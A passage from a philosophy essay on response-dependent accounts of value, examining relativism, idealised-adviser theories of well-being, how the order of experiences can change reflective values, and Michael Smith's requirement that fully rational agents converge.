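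An obvious objection is that "wrong for the Mbuti" sounds like a remark from an anthropology textbook, which nobody would feel bound by. Velleman, drawing on Perry, replies that a moral claim guides people only if they leave "for us" unspoken, and he compares this to giving directions. If he is walking down Fifth Avenue and asks the way to Washington Square, "it's straight ahead" helps him. "It is straight ahead of David Velleman at noon on 1 January 2020" states the same fact but helps him only if he knows who he is and what time it is. This is a good explanation of why moral claims seem to lose their force when we spell out the group. The mother-in-law would not say "it would have been good for Ridge people", even if that was the fact she was stating.

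Velleman also explains why reasons should differ between communities. To deal with one another, people have to interpret one another quickly, which is easier if everyone nearby is angered by roughly the same things and admires roughly the same people. Considerations would have no weight as reasons without these shared attitudes. Asking whose reasons are the real ones, apart from any perspective, is like asking for the correct directions to Washington Square without a starting point. Velleman starts from the attitudes a community actually shares, whereas Lewis starts from what people would value under ideal conditions, but a follower of Lewis could use the same defence.

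Velleman thinks an outsider can still argue with the Kikuyu by looking for reasons within the Kikuyu way of life to give up the practice. He is hopeful about this but counsels humility, because the two sides may still not have found common ground when the conversation ends. There is less room for hope with the Ridge and the Valley because, by stipulation, Ridge people have already taken into account everything in their own outlook that counts against hitting back.

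His comparison with directions also makes relativism look more peaceful than it is. Two walkers who approach Washington Square from opposite sides need opposite directions, and they both get there. But the woman who married into a Ridge family does not know which group's directions apply to her. And if a Ridge man hits a Valley man in the market, the Ridge man has reason to strike the same blow that the Valley man has reason to condemn.

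### How much relativism is left

MacFarlane, in comments on Baghramian and Coliva's *Relativism*, says that in the broadest sense a relativist could be anyone who thinks that aesthetic judgements always refer implicitly to a standard of taste, and that there are many legitimate standards, none of them privileged. If we apply this to value in general, the indexical, presuppositional, *de se* and assessor-relative theories are all relativist once ideal responses differ, because none of them implies that retaliation is good, or that it is not good, without qualification.

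Pure expressivism is the exception. An expressivist on the Ridge can call Valley people wrong without explaining further, because she does not claim that people's responses make things good. A response-dependent theorist does claim this, and he has two conflicting sets of responses to choose from. Adding a conflict of attitudes to his theory explains why the two communities keep arguing, but it gives him no reason to choose one set over the other.

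These theories make relativism easier to accept because they allow people to mean what they say, oppose each other and try to change each other's minds. That is probably enough for disagreements about restaurants and roller coasters. The Valley man in the market may want more, because although he can call the blow wrong and try to prevent the next one, he cannot correctly say that the man who hit him has overlooked anything.

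## What idealised information and reflection do to a person's values

The Ridge and the Valley each have a single ideal response to insults only because the example stipulates it. A real person might come to value retaliation if she learned and reflected in one way, and to reject it if she did so in another. Response-dependent accounts would then have a problem even if the reference group contained only the speaker, because she would have no single set of values.

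### What ideal conditions involve

Lewis requires the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. A person considering a feud, for example, must imagine what it would be like to send a son out to the fields every morning during one, as well as know that it can last forty years. This requirement covers how well she must know the thing but leaves open what she should do if her values conflict.

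Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, tests desires by a process he calls "cognitive psychotherapy". A person can do this without a therapist, by repeatedly bringing the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moment. A desire is rational if it survives this process. For example, a man who was bitten as a child might avoid all dogs. If he often pictured how harmless most dogs are, his aversion might fade, in which case Brandt would count it as irrational.

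Adrian Piper objects, in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, that Brandt's method of repeated exposure is conditioning and not deliberation, so at best it separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. It might not even do that. A medical student who repeatedly and vividly confronts injuries may stop being upset by them, but that would not show that her earlier distress was irrational. Brandt says he wants to keep in touch with reality, so he counts a desire as irrational only if repeated exposure "would actually diminish it". Piper replies, elsewhere in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, that "would actually" still describes an imaginary process. This second objection is weaker, because there can be a fact about what would happen to a desire, just as there is a fact about whether a glass would break if dropped. Every response-dependent account relies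 on such facts.

The philosopher Bernard Williams has a model, set out by Hills (2008) in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, that looks more like ordinary thinking. A person starts from everything that already motivates him, including his loyalties, projects and emotional habits. He corrects his false beliefs, so a thirsty man who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink the petrol. Then he deliberates. He might look for the most convenient way to get what he wants, fit two projects into a week by doing one first, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to him, or work out what would make an evening entertaining. He may lose some desires and gain others, as when someone realises that she prefers chess to draughts because it allows more variety. But every new desire must develop from his existing motives. If nothing in a man's motives could lead him to want to give to charity,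 he has no reason to give.

Being fully rational in Williams's sense requires knowing the relevant facts as well as making good use of the available information. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, gives the example of someone who leaves a building because the fire alarm is ringing. If there is no fire, leaving is still reasonable, but she is not fully rational in this sense because she does not know that there is no fire.

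Michael Smith accepts most of Williams's model but adds that the ideal person must not be depressed or apathetic, and must try to make her desires coherent and unified. She asks whether a particular desire fits into a more general outlook, and tends to discard it if it doesn't. Hills doubts that rationality requires this. In Hills's example, someone likes greyhounds because they are strong, poodles because they are elegant and Chihuahuas because they fit in a purse. If this person generalises to a love of dogs, he will also love Scottish terriers, which he might otherwise have disliked. Many people would generalise, but Hills sees nothing irrational in stopping at three breeds. Hills also denies that conflicting desires are like contradictory beliefs. A person with five dollars may want to give all of it to each of two charities, and she would not be better off caring about only one of them.

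Hills is right that desires can conflict without anything having gone wrong. Even if reason demanded unity, there would often be more than one way to achieve it. The Ridge woman who narrowed her principle to insults between adults could instead have kept it unchanged and given up her scruple about hitting children. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, accepts that people can have very different intrinsic desires without any apparent lack of coherence or unity. It seems that one person could also end up with either of two very different sets of intrinsic desires, without any apparent lack of coherence or unity in either.

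### Copying an ideal self and taking its advice

Even if we knew what a person's ideal self would be like, we could not define her good as whatever that self would want for itself. That definition treats the ideal self as an exemplar to copy, and a post on the forum LessWrong by crazy88 and a co-author shows why this fails. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it is showing. Her fully informed self already knows the times and has no desire to look them up, so if she copied it she would never find out.

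Peter Railton's 1986 account avoids the problem by treating the ideal self as an adviser. A person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he contemplated his present situation with full and vivid information, reasoned without error and always took suitable means to his ends. The adviser knows the film times, but also knows that the actual person doesn't, and wants her to look them up.

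The difference between the exemplar and adviser models matters for faults of character as well as for ignorance. If a guest insulted a quick-tempered man, his ideal self could walk over and talk it through, but the man himself would throw a punch. On the exemplar model he should walk over, as his ideal self would, while on the adviser model he should go home, because that is what his ideal self would advise given his temper. Smith also prefers the adviser model.

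However, an adviser is useful only if it cares about the person in the right way. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), suggests that a self accustomed to perfect knowledge and rationality might see the ordinary person's life much as we might see our own after an accident that caused severe mental damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead. That judgement would reflect how far her life falls short of the adviser's, even though her life might be quite good.

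According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper of the same year, Connie Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An idealised adviser's recommendations may lack this connection. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends their faults. Her adviser has to empathise with the friends to understand how her remarks affect them, and might then want her to keep quiet. If she has no empathy herself, this advice may mean as little to her as a chocolate lover's recommendations mean to someone who hates chocolate.

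Rosati also argues that people may have ideals that conflict with their present motives, and that full-information accounts overlook this by identifying a person with those motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), replies that ideals can be among a person's motives. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, her adviser can appeal to that wish. This reply is good for people who already have the ideal. If she has no such wish, the theorist must say either that kindness is not good for her or that the advice counts even though she could never care about it. The second answer gives up much of the link with motivation that made response-dependence attractive.

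### Whether one mind can hold all the information

Brandt's and Railton's theories concern what is good for a particular person, while Williams's and Smith's concern reasons for action. Sobel finds the two kinds of theory remarkably similar and thinks that objections to one generally affect the other. These objections also affect Lewis's formula for value, because it too depends on how someone would respond once fully acquainted with the options.

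Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could be fully acquainted with all the lives they could lead. He thinks that only someone who has lived certain lives can judge them, and that living one first can make it impossible to experience another without bias. A woman who has spent forty years in a silent convent, for example, cannot then find out what it is like to live in a noisy city without ever having known silence.

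He considers a way around this, in which the ideal self lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all its memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life is different from living it, and a person who remembers hundreds of lives may be unable to see any of them as she saw it at the time. She might also go mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps nobody enough like the original person would.

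Rosati doubts that an adviser who appreciated everything would have a point of view. A person can choose between liquorice and peach ice cream without changing their tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness means deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to be so changeable that it had no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin fairly points out that this argument makes such an adviser hard to imagine but doesn't prove it impossible. Beaulieu thinks a good enough memory would let the adviser appreciate both outlooks.

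A related worry is that the adviser, even if it had a personality, would be a different person from the one it advises. One reply is that it need only develop from her through a continuous series of changes. But a long enough series of small changes can end almost anywhere, so continuity alone does not explain why this adviser rather than another has authority over her.

How facts are presented also matters. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that the same fact can reach a person through different media, which may affect her desires differently. She might learn how many people died in a feud from a figure in a report, or from a photograph of each of them. Requiring the most vivid presentation would favour photographs, and therefore facts that are easy to photograph, such as a man's death, over facts that are harder to photograph, such as forty years of living down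 an insult. Brandt cannot choose the medium that produces the right desires, because his test is supposed to determine which desires are right.

Don Loeb's objections, also from 1995, are more practical. According to *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of this debate by the writer Gwern, Loeb objects that learning enough could take lifetimes. Gwern replies that an idealised being need not share our limits. Loeb appeals to the laws of psychology, and Gwern answers that they describe only one of the many kinds of mind that physics allows. That is true, but the less the adviser's mind resembles a human one, the harder it is to see why its wishes settle what is good for a human being.

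### Asking for less

Norlin suggests a more modest standard, an adviser who knows only as much about the options as the person herself is capable of knowing. Rosati's arguments apply to an adviser who knows everything about the options, but might not apply to this one. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) also looks for a middle position, between theories that use people's actual preferences and theories that use their ideal ones. It argues that theories using informed preferences are more plausible than critics maintain, but concedes that they face significant conceptual and practical challenges.

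Norlin adds that how much information an account requires does not affect whether it is relativist. A person could accept both full information and relativism, or reject both, even though limited information may seem to go with a personal viewpoint and full information with one from which things look the same to everyone.

Requiring less information creates other problems. Loeb argues that if only the science of a person's own day counts, her good becomes relative to that science in an implausible way. By that standard, heavy smoking might have been good for a man in 1900 who would have given it up at once had he known about lung cancer. Norlin's standard avoids this, since the man was capable of understanding the facts about cancer. But a person may be able to learn any one of a thousand things without being able to hold them all in mind together. Two versions of her could then each be as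 well informed as she can be, yet know different things and therefore want different things.

Gwern would drop the demand that the ideal self never make a mistake. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. If a bomb will go off when a certain program stops, a follower of utilitarianism or almost any other moral theory may be unable to work out what to do. An argument that rejects the ideal self for being fallible would therefore also reject almost every moral theory.

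This reply works if we consult an ideal self to find out what is good. The LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal for a powerful AI makes the same distinction. The proposal needs a reasonably accurate method of finding out what people value, not a definition of value. Lewis's theory defines value, so he cannot call the ideal response a good approximation to something else, and he has to say which conditions count as ideal.

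Two other replies, which Gwern also describes, try to show that the ideal self's task is easier than Sobel thinks. In a 2006 thesis, Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives two at a time, with a points system to deal with ties and circular rankings. The ideal self then doesn't have to consider every life at once, but it must still compare the sympathetic life with the obtuse one, the comparison that troubled Rosati. Anton Tupa, in a thesis of the same year, argues that a judge could adequately assess a life from facts about it, without adopting the point of view of the person living it. He doubts that knowing what an experience is like has much to do with evaluating it. If he is right, Sobel's problem disappears, but Lewis also loses his reason for requiring imaginative acquaintance.

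### The same experiences in a different order

Even someone who forgets nothing and makes no mistakes may end up with different values depending on the order in which she learns things. Take the woman from the Valley who married into a Ridge family. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 measures how much she approves of answering an insult with force. She judges answering with force good if the number is above 0.5 and not good if it is below, and she starts at exactly 0.5.

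Two experiences await her. One is a long talk with a man who let an insult pass and has lived with the shame ever since. By itself it speaks entirely for retaliation, so it has a value of 1. The other is an afternoon with a woman whose husband died in a feud, which has a value of 0. Each experience moves her halfway from her current position towards its own value:

*new approval = old approval + 0.5 × (value of the experience − old approval)*

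| Order | Start | After the first experience | After the second | Is retaliation good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shamed man, then the widow | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | No |
| The widow, then the shamed man | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | Yes |

She has the same two experiences in both cases but reaches opposite verdicts, because her verdict depends on who speaks to her last. This holds for any starting point *s* strictly between 0 and 1. She ends at 0.25*s* + 0.25, which is below 0.5, when the widow speaks last, and at 0.25*s* + 0.5, which is above 0.5, when the shamed man does.

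Brandt's repeated exposure does not help. If she went back and forth between the two of them for years, her approval would end up alternating between about one third after each visit to the widow and about two thirds after each talk with the man, so her verdict would depend on which of them she saw last.

People may not change their minds by a formula like this one. If she gave equal weight to her original view and to each experience, she would end at (0.5 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.5 in either order. The example shows only that full information does not guarantee a single answer, because the answer also depends on how she responds to the information. We could require her to give everything equal weight, but this is a substantial rule about how to reflect. Someone might reasonably think that meeting the widow *should* change how she hears complaints about lost honour.

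Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers cleanse his palate between flavours and vary the order, in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first one. They know that the toothpaste should be removed because it interferes with learning what eating vanilla is like for him. Sobel thinks idealisation in general serves to give people an accurate understanding of what their options would be like. But when the widow's grief changes how the woman hears the man's story, it is unclear whether the grief interferes as the toothpaste does or helps her understand the story properly.

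### Combining the paths

One repair is to average over the possible orders. In the example, the average of 0.375 and 0.625 is 0.5, which is on the threshold, so there is no verdict. For other starting points the average is 0.25*s* + 0.375, which is above 0.5 only if *s* is. A woman who began at 0.6 would end at 0.525. So when the experiences balance, averaging leaves her with a weaker form of the opinion she had before she reflected. That might be the right result, but it means reflection has not corrected her opinion.

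Averaging also requires a common scale. The LessWrong post notes that comparing the strength of one person's preferences at different times raises the same difficulty as comparing the preferences of different people. It suggests a kind of parliament, in which versions of the person that developed from different starting times and along different paths vote and trade with one another. According to the post, this escapes all of Sobel's objections except the one about being better off dead. But the post concedes that no member would have the experience to compare its own life with all the others, and that if most paths led to madness, members chosen at random might produce "a vote by the mad". The result would also depend on the voting rules. Someone might learn a lot from such a parliament, but it is less plausible that its votes make things good for her.

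Under another repair, something is good only if she would value it at the end of every path. This is as demanding as requiring unanimity on the island. Suppose she has three experiences, two with a value of 1 and one with a value of 0. Starting from 0.5, she ends at 0.8125 if the unfavourable one comes first, 0.6875 if it comes second and 0.4375 if it comes last. Although two thirds of her evidence supports retaliation, the last of these orders is enough to stop it from being good.

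If a person could reflect along enough different paths, she would probably come to reject almost any of her values on at least one of them, perhaps because a skilled demagogue persuades her when she is exhausted. The theorist will want to exclude that path, and it is easy to agree that exhaustion is a reason to do so. It is harder to say what is wrong with a moving novel that turns altruists into egoists without misleading them about any facts. Its readers may say that it opened their eyes, while people who haven't read it may call it brainwashing.

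The woman's own views about how to reflect may not be enough to decide which paths count. She might say that she ought to see the widow last, because a death is more serious than a loss of face, but she was reflecting partly to find out how serious one is compared with the other. She may also have no settled view about how to reflect, or one that changes with her mood.

We cannot learn which path was better by asking her once she has reflected, because she would approve of whichever path she had taken. Someone who had been thoroughly brainwashed might be just as grateful. She might say that the shamed man had cured her of sentimentality if she heard him last, or that the widow had cured her of vanity if she saw the widow last.

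The remaining option is to accept that there is sometimes no answer. A commenter on Gwern's outline compares the problem with baldness, where a definition that drew a sharp line between two almost identical heads would be worse for doing so. Similarly, if some of a person's well-informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, neither life may be better for her. This seems right for many choices, such as between two good careers. Much would still be settled, since she would probably reject some things, such as poisoning a village well over an insult, on every path of reflection we would take seriously.

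How serious this problem is depends on how often different orders of experience lead to different values, which is a question for psychology. When they do, the woman can treat her possible selves as advisers who disagree, but she has to decide for herself which to trust. A theorist who still wants a verdict can say that retaliation is good for her relative to one order of experiences and not relative to the other. That would be relativism about a single person, without any comparison between communities.

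## The requirement that all ideal agents converge

Michael Smith tried to exclude relativism altogether. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he held that there are normative reasons only if all fully rational agents would converge in their desires. On his view, if two people reflected perfectly and still wanted different things, there would be no normative reasons at all, rather than separate reasons for each person.

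Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the agent's point of view*, derives the claim that all ideal agents converge from two ideas that look harmless. The first is that what is desirable for us to do is what we would desire to do if we were fully rational. The second is that what is desirable does not vary from person to person. Together, they imply that what we would desire if fully rational cannot vary either.

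Smith defines a fully rational agent as one with true beliefs and a coherent, unified set of desires. He doesn't specify any value that the agent must end up with, so the definition alone doesn't guarantee this agreement. Humeans think that correct deliberation could in principle lead to a desire for anything, and so to different reasons for different people. Smith rejects this conclusion but largely agrees with Humeans about how to deliberate. Sobel argues that Smith therefore has to say either that a rational desire gives a reason only if all rational agents share it, or that a desire isn't rational unless they would all reach it.

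### Why reasons would need agreement

One of Smith's arguments is that people who disagree about reasons seem to be discussing a single question, as when a Ridge man says that there is a reason to answer insults with force and a Valley man denies it. If "reason" referred to whatever the speaker would want on reflection, they would be discussing two different questions. Howard compares "reason" with words like "polite". A traveller who learns that he has been rude by the local code can regard this as merely a curious fact about the locals, unless he wants to avoid offending them. Smith thinks that our concept of a reason is not relative in this way.

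Smith's other argument is that reasons would lose their authority if they rested on arbitrary desires. A belief can avoid being arbitrary by being true, but a desire for something for its own sake is neither true nor false. It can belong to a perfectly coherent set of desires and still be a personal quirk. Smith argues that if people's reasons depended on the desires they happened to start with, those reasons would depend on "an entirely arbitrary matter", and arbitrariness tends to undermine a consideration's claim to justify anything. He therefore required that deliberation lead everyone to the same desires, whatever desires they started with. *Converging on values* (Hubin, 1999) quotes Smith as saying that "reason itself determines the content of our fully rational desires".

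Both arguments rest on Smith's view that moral facts entail categorical reasons, which people have whatever they want. On this view, a man who enjoys cruelty still has a reason to stop if every rational agent, including his own rational self, would want him to.

### What has to converge

Sobel shows that Smith needs a demanding kind of convergence. Humeans on the Ridge and in the Valley could agree about each agent's reasons even if their own desires had nothing in common. Smith requires ideal agents to have the same desires as well.

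When Smith says that rational agents converge, he means that their desires have the same *de se* content, the self-directed kind that Egan uses in his account of value judgements. If you and I each want the larger slice of cake for ourselves, our desires have the same *de se* content, but we want incompatible states of the world. We would want the same state of the world if we both wanted you to have the larger slice. If all rational agents wanted only their own pleasure, they would converge in Smith's sense, though their desires might still conflict.

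The significance of an agreement also depends on how we describe it. Two people may both want to hear the Rolling Stones album *Exile on Main Street* very loud, or may merely both want to hear some music. Sobel calls the first shared desire "thicker". Perhaps all rational agents want to live a good life, but this desire is too thin to settle any question about insults. Sobel worries that a defender of convergence could answer every counterexample by moving to a thinner description, much as someone might point out that the Ridge and the Valley both value self-respect.

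Rational agents might want the same things in a few matters, in most, or in all. Smith claimed in 1994 that they would converge fully.

### Tastes and ideals

Food preferences make full convergence on thickly described objects look hopeless. Some people prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and learning more facts or becoming more coherent will not change their minds.

Smith's solution is to treat a taste as part of a person's circumstances. He prefers beer to wine. If a friend prefers wine, the excellent wine at the local bar gives the friend a reason to go there but gives Smith none. Yet Smith can agree that he would have a reason to go if he preferred wine himself. Beer drinkers and wine drinkers can therefore share a conditional desire:

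*If I am in circumstances C, which include my preferring wine, let me go to the wine bar.*

This method cannot remove every difference between people. It would put the love of honour into the Ridge man's circumstances and the love of restraint into the Valley man's, so that everyone could agree about what to do in each. Sobel uses Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals to show why this does not always work. Gibbard dislikes spinach but regards this as a matter of taste, so he is willing to eat it in a situation where he likes it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, so he wants himself not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be.

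A Ridge woman who holds honour as an ideal wants herself to answer insults even if she comes to prefer letting them pass. So she will not share the conditional desire "if I prefer to let insults pass, let me do so". Appealing to a shared conditional desire works in the wine example only because nobody at the bar regards beer as an ideal.

On Smith's theory, rational agents must agree both about which preferences are ideals and about which ideals to have. Rational agents could also converge if they had no ideals and always wanted to satisfy whatever preferences they found themselves with, but a Humean could accept that, and Smith presents his theory as anti-Humean.

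The convergence requirement covers more than morality. Gibbard calls an ideal "existential" if it is a choice about what kind of person to be that the chooser does not think reason dictates. In Sobel's example, someone wants to dress fashionably even if she stops caring about fashion, but does not think that shabby people are irrational. If all rational agents had to share her ideal, she would be wrong to think it optional, and fully rational agents have no false beliefs. If they did not all share it, convergence would fail. Sobel concludes that existential ideals would have to disappear, which is a lot to require of people who have only chosen what kind of person to be.

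### Contingent and necessary convergence

It also matters whose desires have to match. Let *D(a, x)* mean that agent *a* would desire *x* under ideal conditions, let ∀*a* mean "for every agent *a* who exists", and let □ mean "in every possible world". Then:

*Contingent convergence on x: ∀a D(a, x), but not □∀a D(a, x)*

*Necessary convergence on x: □∀a D(a, x)*

In 2024, Smith explained why only necessary convergence would serve his purpose. If everyone who exists desired only one thing for its own sake, as much pleasure in the world as possible, they would converge, but only contingently. In another possible world, everyone might desire only something other than pleasure, and the moral facts there would be different. Smith counts this variation as relativism and as inconsistent with the objectivity of morality.

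Rigidifying would not remove the accident, since we might still have wanted something other than pleasure in the first place.

Smith uses "relativism" broadly here, since nobody who exists in his example disputes the value of pleasure. Still, there is good reason to require more than agreement among those who exist. Sobel remarks that if such agreement were enough, we could "make ourselves right by killing dissenters". If the Ridge wiped out the Valley, the survivors would converge on retaliation, but it would be absurd to say that the massacre had given them a reason they previously lacked.

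Hubin makes a related point about human nature. Two people who begin by caring only about their own friends might look for a relevant difference between friends and strangers, find none, and end up wanting everyone to flourish. He sees no reason to expect two people to converge if one wants others to flourish for its own sake and the other wants them to suffer and die. Perhaps no human being is like the second person, or perhaps every such person has other desires that would lead them to change, but in either case convergence would be a matter of luck. Smith has also argued that the history of moral argument supports convergence, but even a perfect record among human beings might reflect their common humanity rather than their rationality.

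Reflection might also make people disagree more. In Hubin's example, one person initially favours a slightly more progressive income tax than another does. As both learn the facts and make their views coherent, one becomes a radical egalitarian and the other comes to want a laissez-faire society.

Hubin defines an "admissible successor" of a set of desires as any set that a person could reach from it, without rational error, by correcting her beliefs and deliberating as Smith describes. His underdetermination thesis is that at least one set of desires has at least two admissible successors. The woman who visits the widow and the shamed man may be an example, since her initial desires can lead to either of two sets. If the thesis is true, full convergence fails even among agents who begin with identical desires. Partial convergence could still hold, provided that all the admissible successors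 of every possible initial set shared some desires.

Smith now thinks his 1994 case for expecting necessary convergence was circular. He defends a narrower necessary convergence with a new argument about the nature of agency. Whether reasons require convergence is a separate question from whether convergence would occur.

### Reasons without agreement

Suppose that the man who cares only about how many spoons he owns could be fully rational. Smith's original requirement then implies that nobody has a reason to take their hand off a hot stove, because ideal agents don't all converge, and without convergence there are no reasons. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously. He prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and he thinks this preference alone gives him a reason to choose chocolate.

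He suggests a milder version, on which a person has a particular reason if and only if all rational agents would converge on the relevant desire in those circumstances. Disagreement about spoons would then not affect reasons involving the stove. Smith's treatment of tastes also seems to handle the ice cream case, since everyone could share the desire to have chocolate if they like it best.

But this still makes Sobel's reason depend on everyone else. A fully rational ascetic could hold plain eating as an ideal. He would want himself to refuse chocolate even if he loved it, so he would not share the conditional desire, and Sobel's reason would disappear. Smith would have to say either that Sobel gets no more benefit from chocolate than from vanilla, or that he has no reason to seek his own benefit. Neither is plausible, and it is hard to see why the ascetic's ideal should affect Sobel's reason.

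Smith now says he was wrong to insist that non-moral reasons rest on non-arbitrary desires. He thinks such reasons are arbitrary because it is up to each of us how to live, and even ideal agents may choose very different lives. His revised view also allows for the woman with an ideal of dressing well. He keeps the convergence requirement for moral reasons, which he still takes to be categorical.

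The argument about subject matter is similarly limited. Humeans can disagree about any particular person's reasons. The mother-in-law and the brother might argue about whether the woman who married into the Ridge family had a reason to hit her guest. On a Humean view, they would be arguing about what she would want if she deliberated properly. Sobel compares this with arguing about the effects of red wine on the body, a question that has an answer even if it is hard to find.

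Smith can reply that this leaves out the claims that matter most to him. A person who says there is a reason not to torture means a reason for everybody, and is not predicting one person's psychology. Sobel grants that Humeans probably cannot vindicate such claims. He denies that they must therefore give up the idea of a reason, and he is right, because a theory without universal reasons can still include a particular person's reason to catch the noon train.

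Sobel distinguishes two things that Smith might mean in his claim about arbitrariness. If he means that people cannot take a desire seriously once they see that it is rationally optional, sincere Humeans are counterexamples. If he means that such a desire cannot justify anything, he has assumed what Humeans deny.

### Whether moral commitment needs more than contingent support

Lenman (1999), in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, extends the argument about ice cream to morality. Reason does not require Romeo to like girls, let alone Juliet. If someone proved this to him, he would not care, and Lenman sees no reason for him to. Having no reason *for* a desire is different from having no reason to pursue what one desires.

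Smith would naturally reply that justice is unlike romance. In the 1989 symposium with Lewis and Johnston, he argued that if we saw our moral attitudes as mere products of upbringing, we could no longer take seriously the idea of disapproving of people who lacked them.

Lenman thinks we can draw the distinction without appealing to reason. He would not mind if a medicine took away his taste for Coca-Cola as a side effect, but he would mind very much if it took away his aversion to betraying his friends, because by his present standards he would become contemptible. Moral attitudes apply to people who do not share them, including one's own future self. Lenman could also call the social arrangements on an imaginary planet unjust even if nobody there greatly cared. His judgements apply to every possible world, although it is contingent that he makes them.

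Smith concedes some of this, but he is troubled by the symmetry. I despise the version of me in another possible world who is indifferent to justice, and he despises me in turn. "How peculiar each of these attitudes seems", Smith writes, when we set them side by side. He thinks a belief in a real justification would explain my attitude better. Lenman replies that any outlook seems strange from far enough away. He adds that people can say a great deal to justify an interest in justice if they may appeal to other things they care about, and that they lack only a justification that would move every rational being.

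Lenman tests whether moral criticism depends on such a justification by considering the daleks, aliens from the television series *Doctor Who* who want above all to conquer territory and exterminate everyone else. Their ingenuity and logic make them dangerous. We disagree with them about what to do, but we have no reason to expect that more reflection would lead them to agree with us.

Smith argues that we must expect fully rational agents to converge. If one person calls an act right and another denies this, at least one of their judgements is false, so it is open to rational criticism, and fully rational agents would not make it. Lenman replies with a dilemma about truth. On an undemanding notion of truth, like Crispin Wright's, a moral judgement can be false without its holder having reasoned badly. On a more demanding notion, disagreement alone does not show that the judgements are true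 or false at all. Two people can disagree about whether a gallery should buy a Turner or a Pollock without either thinking that perfect reasoning would settle it.

Smith protests that calling someone malignant would then be like saying that he comes from Berlin. Lenman accepts more of this comparison than one might expect. How much either description matters to listeners depends on what they care about. A police officer who arrests a murderer has to justify the arrest to colleagues, the courts and the community, but he can do his job properly even if nothing he says would persuade the murderer.

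Lenman also asks what we would say if the daleks won the argument and perfect reasoning led everyone to value extermination. He thinks we would say "so much the worse for the categorical requirements of reason", and he infers that we were never relying on them. Smith has a partial defence, because in 1994 he counted a reason as moral only if it had the right sort of content, such as concern for people's flourishing or equal respect. He would not have to call extermination morally right, but he would still have to accept the bad conclusion that we had reason to exterminate and no moral reason against it.

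Lenman argues convincingly that people could keep their moral commitments without expecting universal agreement, but he does not show that a response-dependent theory could then avoid relativism. He says that what we tell the daleks is true "by our lights". If goodness consists in what certain agents would value on reflection, what the daleks tell us could equally be true by theirs. Smith's requirement is unnecessary for anyone who accepts this result. To say that the daleks are wrong about what is good, and not only repellent to us, we still need convergence or some other reason to exclude their responses.

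### One life-preserver and two parents

Even where convergence seems most likely, it is not obvious what would count as convergence. In an example from *The Moral Problem*, Smith imagines that a man on a beach can save either two drowning strangers or his own child, and saves his child. Smith recognises both a general reason to save people and a *de se* reason, which the man would express by saying "it's *my* child".

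Howard changes the case so that two parents arrive, each with a child in the water, but there is only one life-preserver. Each parent has a *de se* reason to save their own child. If what we have reason to do is what is desirable, then it is desirable that the first child survive rather than the second, and also that the second survive rather than the first. These claims contradict each other unless the two outcomes are equally desirable. A bystander may see the outcomes as equally desirable, but neither parent does. Smith could treat the parents' preferences as a bias that full rationality would remove, but then "it's my child" would not be the genuine reason he takes it to be.

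If we compare desires by their *de se* content, as Sobel says Smith does, the parents already converge, because each wants *my child* to survive. Howard considers this sameness shallow, because two runners who both want to win have desires that different events would satisfy. He is right that the events differ, but Smith may not need a deeper sameness. On this account, however, "desirable" no longer ranks the outcomes themselves, so the parents' agreement does not determine which child should get the life-preserver.

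In later work, Smith allows that some features make an outcome valuable relative to a particular evaluator. Being my child is such a feature, so each parent can correctly rank their own child's survival higher. Howard objects that relative value of this kind has no proper connection with action. Suppose a demon threatens to harm you unless you *prefer* one saucer of mud to another just like it. The threat may give you a reason to have the preference, but no reason to drink from that saucer. Howard argues that *de se* reasons for preference are also of this "wrong kind", since they are not reasons for everyone. The comparison seems strained, because drinking the mud would do nothing to placate the demon, whereas the fact that a child is yours looks like a reason to try to save the child as well as to hope for the child's survival. Howard says that the argument needs more defence.

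Howard prefers to locate the relativity in the parents' aims. Suppose a trick of the light makes it seem that two children are drowning, yours and a stranger's, when the only child there is yours. Saving "my child" and saving "the stranger's child" would be the same event, but the first aim is more worthy of your desire. Howard holds that it is worthy without qualification, although nobody else can adopt it, because nobody else can think of the child as "mine" in the way you do. Both parents on the beach then have excellent aims, and the contradiction disappears, even though they still have only one life-preserver.

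If rational agents can converge on self-directed aims, the people of the Ridge and the Valley could also converge, but only if they treat their codes as local customs. They could then all share the aim of keeping *my own people's* code, and each community would have reason to go on as before. A Ridge woman who holds honour as an ideal would not share this aim, because she would not want herself to let insults pass even if she had been born in the Valley.

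## Evidence on whether reflection produces agreement

By stipulation, the Ridge woman keeps her ideal of honour even after perfect reflection. It is much harder to find out whether real people would keep theirs, because nobody has ever been fully informed and perfectly reflective. Philosophers therefore have to argue from evidence about people who fall well short of that, or from claims about what any thinker must be like.

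### Moral argument in the past

In 1994 Smith was optimistic about convergence. He pointed out that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that disputes over slavery and women's rights were once as entrenched as any today. He thought the best explanation was that people were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but that reason can discover. If so, better reasoning should produce more agreement.

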